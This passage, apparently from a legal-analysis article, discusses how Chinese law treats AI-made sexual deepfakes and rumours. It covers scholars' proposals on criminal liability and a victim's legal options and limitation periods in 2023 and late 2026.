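Police in Tiantai county, Zhejiang province, detained a schoolteacher for two days in December 2024 for repeating a rumour that a colleague was selling sex, according to Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the Global Times. She had not invented the rumour, and had passed it on in two chat groups of three people each. She sued the police, lost in the first court and appealed. If her conduct was enough for detention, posting a fake nude with a sexual rumour to thousands of strangers should be too.

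The argument is much stronger as a prediction of what usually happens. Unless a case involves profit, large numbers of pictures or a public scandal, the likely penalty is a few days in detention, and only if the police take the complaint seriously. A man who makes a fake and keeps it to himself has infringed the victim's right to her likeness, but he will almost never face any consequences.

Liu Xianquan, a criminal-law scholar, argues in *人工智能时代深度伪造行为的刑法规制* (2026) that making and spreading sexual deepfakes can be defamation, but not the sexual offence of forcible indecency and insult. The existing crime of infringing personal information covers illegally obtaining, selling or providing it. Liu proposes adding illegal use and explicitly including biometric information, with a strict threshold for prosecution. This could matter in a case like the one in Guangzhou, where the woman had made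 her photo public. The person who made the fake may not have obtained the photo illegally, but certainly misused it. It is unclear whether her face in a snapshot would count as biometric information.

Liu is more lenient towards people who share fakes. He would exclude from criminal liability those with only indirect intent, who realised they might cause harm and let it happen. He worries that the criminal law would otherwise interfere too much with legitimate expression.

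Li Bencan (2025), in *网络暴力犯罪处罚范围的教义学建构*, goes further, arguing that committing such an offence online already makes it serious enough for a criminal case. Victims would then not have to count views and reposts. Li wants the law to focus on people who start, organise or incite an attack, without ignoring those who join in. A court could add up a participant's many small acts, much as it adds up sums of money in other crimes.

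Li's approach fits the harm better, because a fake that nobody shares cannot ruin anyone's reputation. But if every online insult is automatically serious, little separates a crime from an offence punished with a few days' detention. The teacher in Tiantai might then have faced a criminal case. Detention seems more proportionate than prison for people who share a fake without knowing whether it is real. Both scholars' reasoning supports a criminal case against the person who made the fake and posted it as real.

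### The woman's options in 2023 and in late 2026

The woman in Guangzhou's most useful evidence when she wrote that she would defend her rights was her old Xiaohongshu post. Xiaoting now advises other victims not to delete such posts, however ashamed they feel. The woman also needed dated screenshots of the fake, the rumours, the accounts and the view counts. She could then have demanded that platforms remove the picture and reported it to the police. The police could have asked the platforms who posted it first.

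If the police had refused, she could have sued a platform to get the poster's details and then sued him for misusing her likeness and damaging her reputation. Judging by the later cases, she might have won an apology and a few thousand yuan after a year or so. An injunction was possible but unlikely. She could also have brought a private prosecution for defamation, or used the Hangzhou case to argue that the state should take over the prosecution, but either would still have required somebody to find him.

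If the same picture appeared in late 2026, the victim would have a better chance of stopping it early. Her lawyer could cite the Supreme People's Court's example of AI-made sexual rumours and request an order against the platforms. The 2023 guidance would give her a stronger case for state prosecution. The police could impose a larger fine, but the maximum detention for defamation would be the same. She would still struggle to find the maker if he had worked on his own computer and posted through a foreign site.

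The victim may still have some of the options she had in 2023. The police could no longer detain the maker of the picture after about six months if they had not discovered the offence by then. But a defamation prosecution has a five-year limitation period, which would run until March 2028 for a picture posted in March 2023. The three-year limit on claims for damages normally starts only when the victim knows both that she was harmed and whom to sue.
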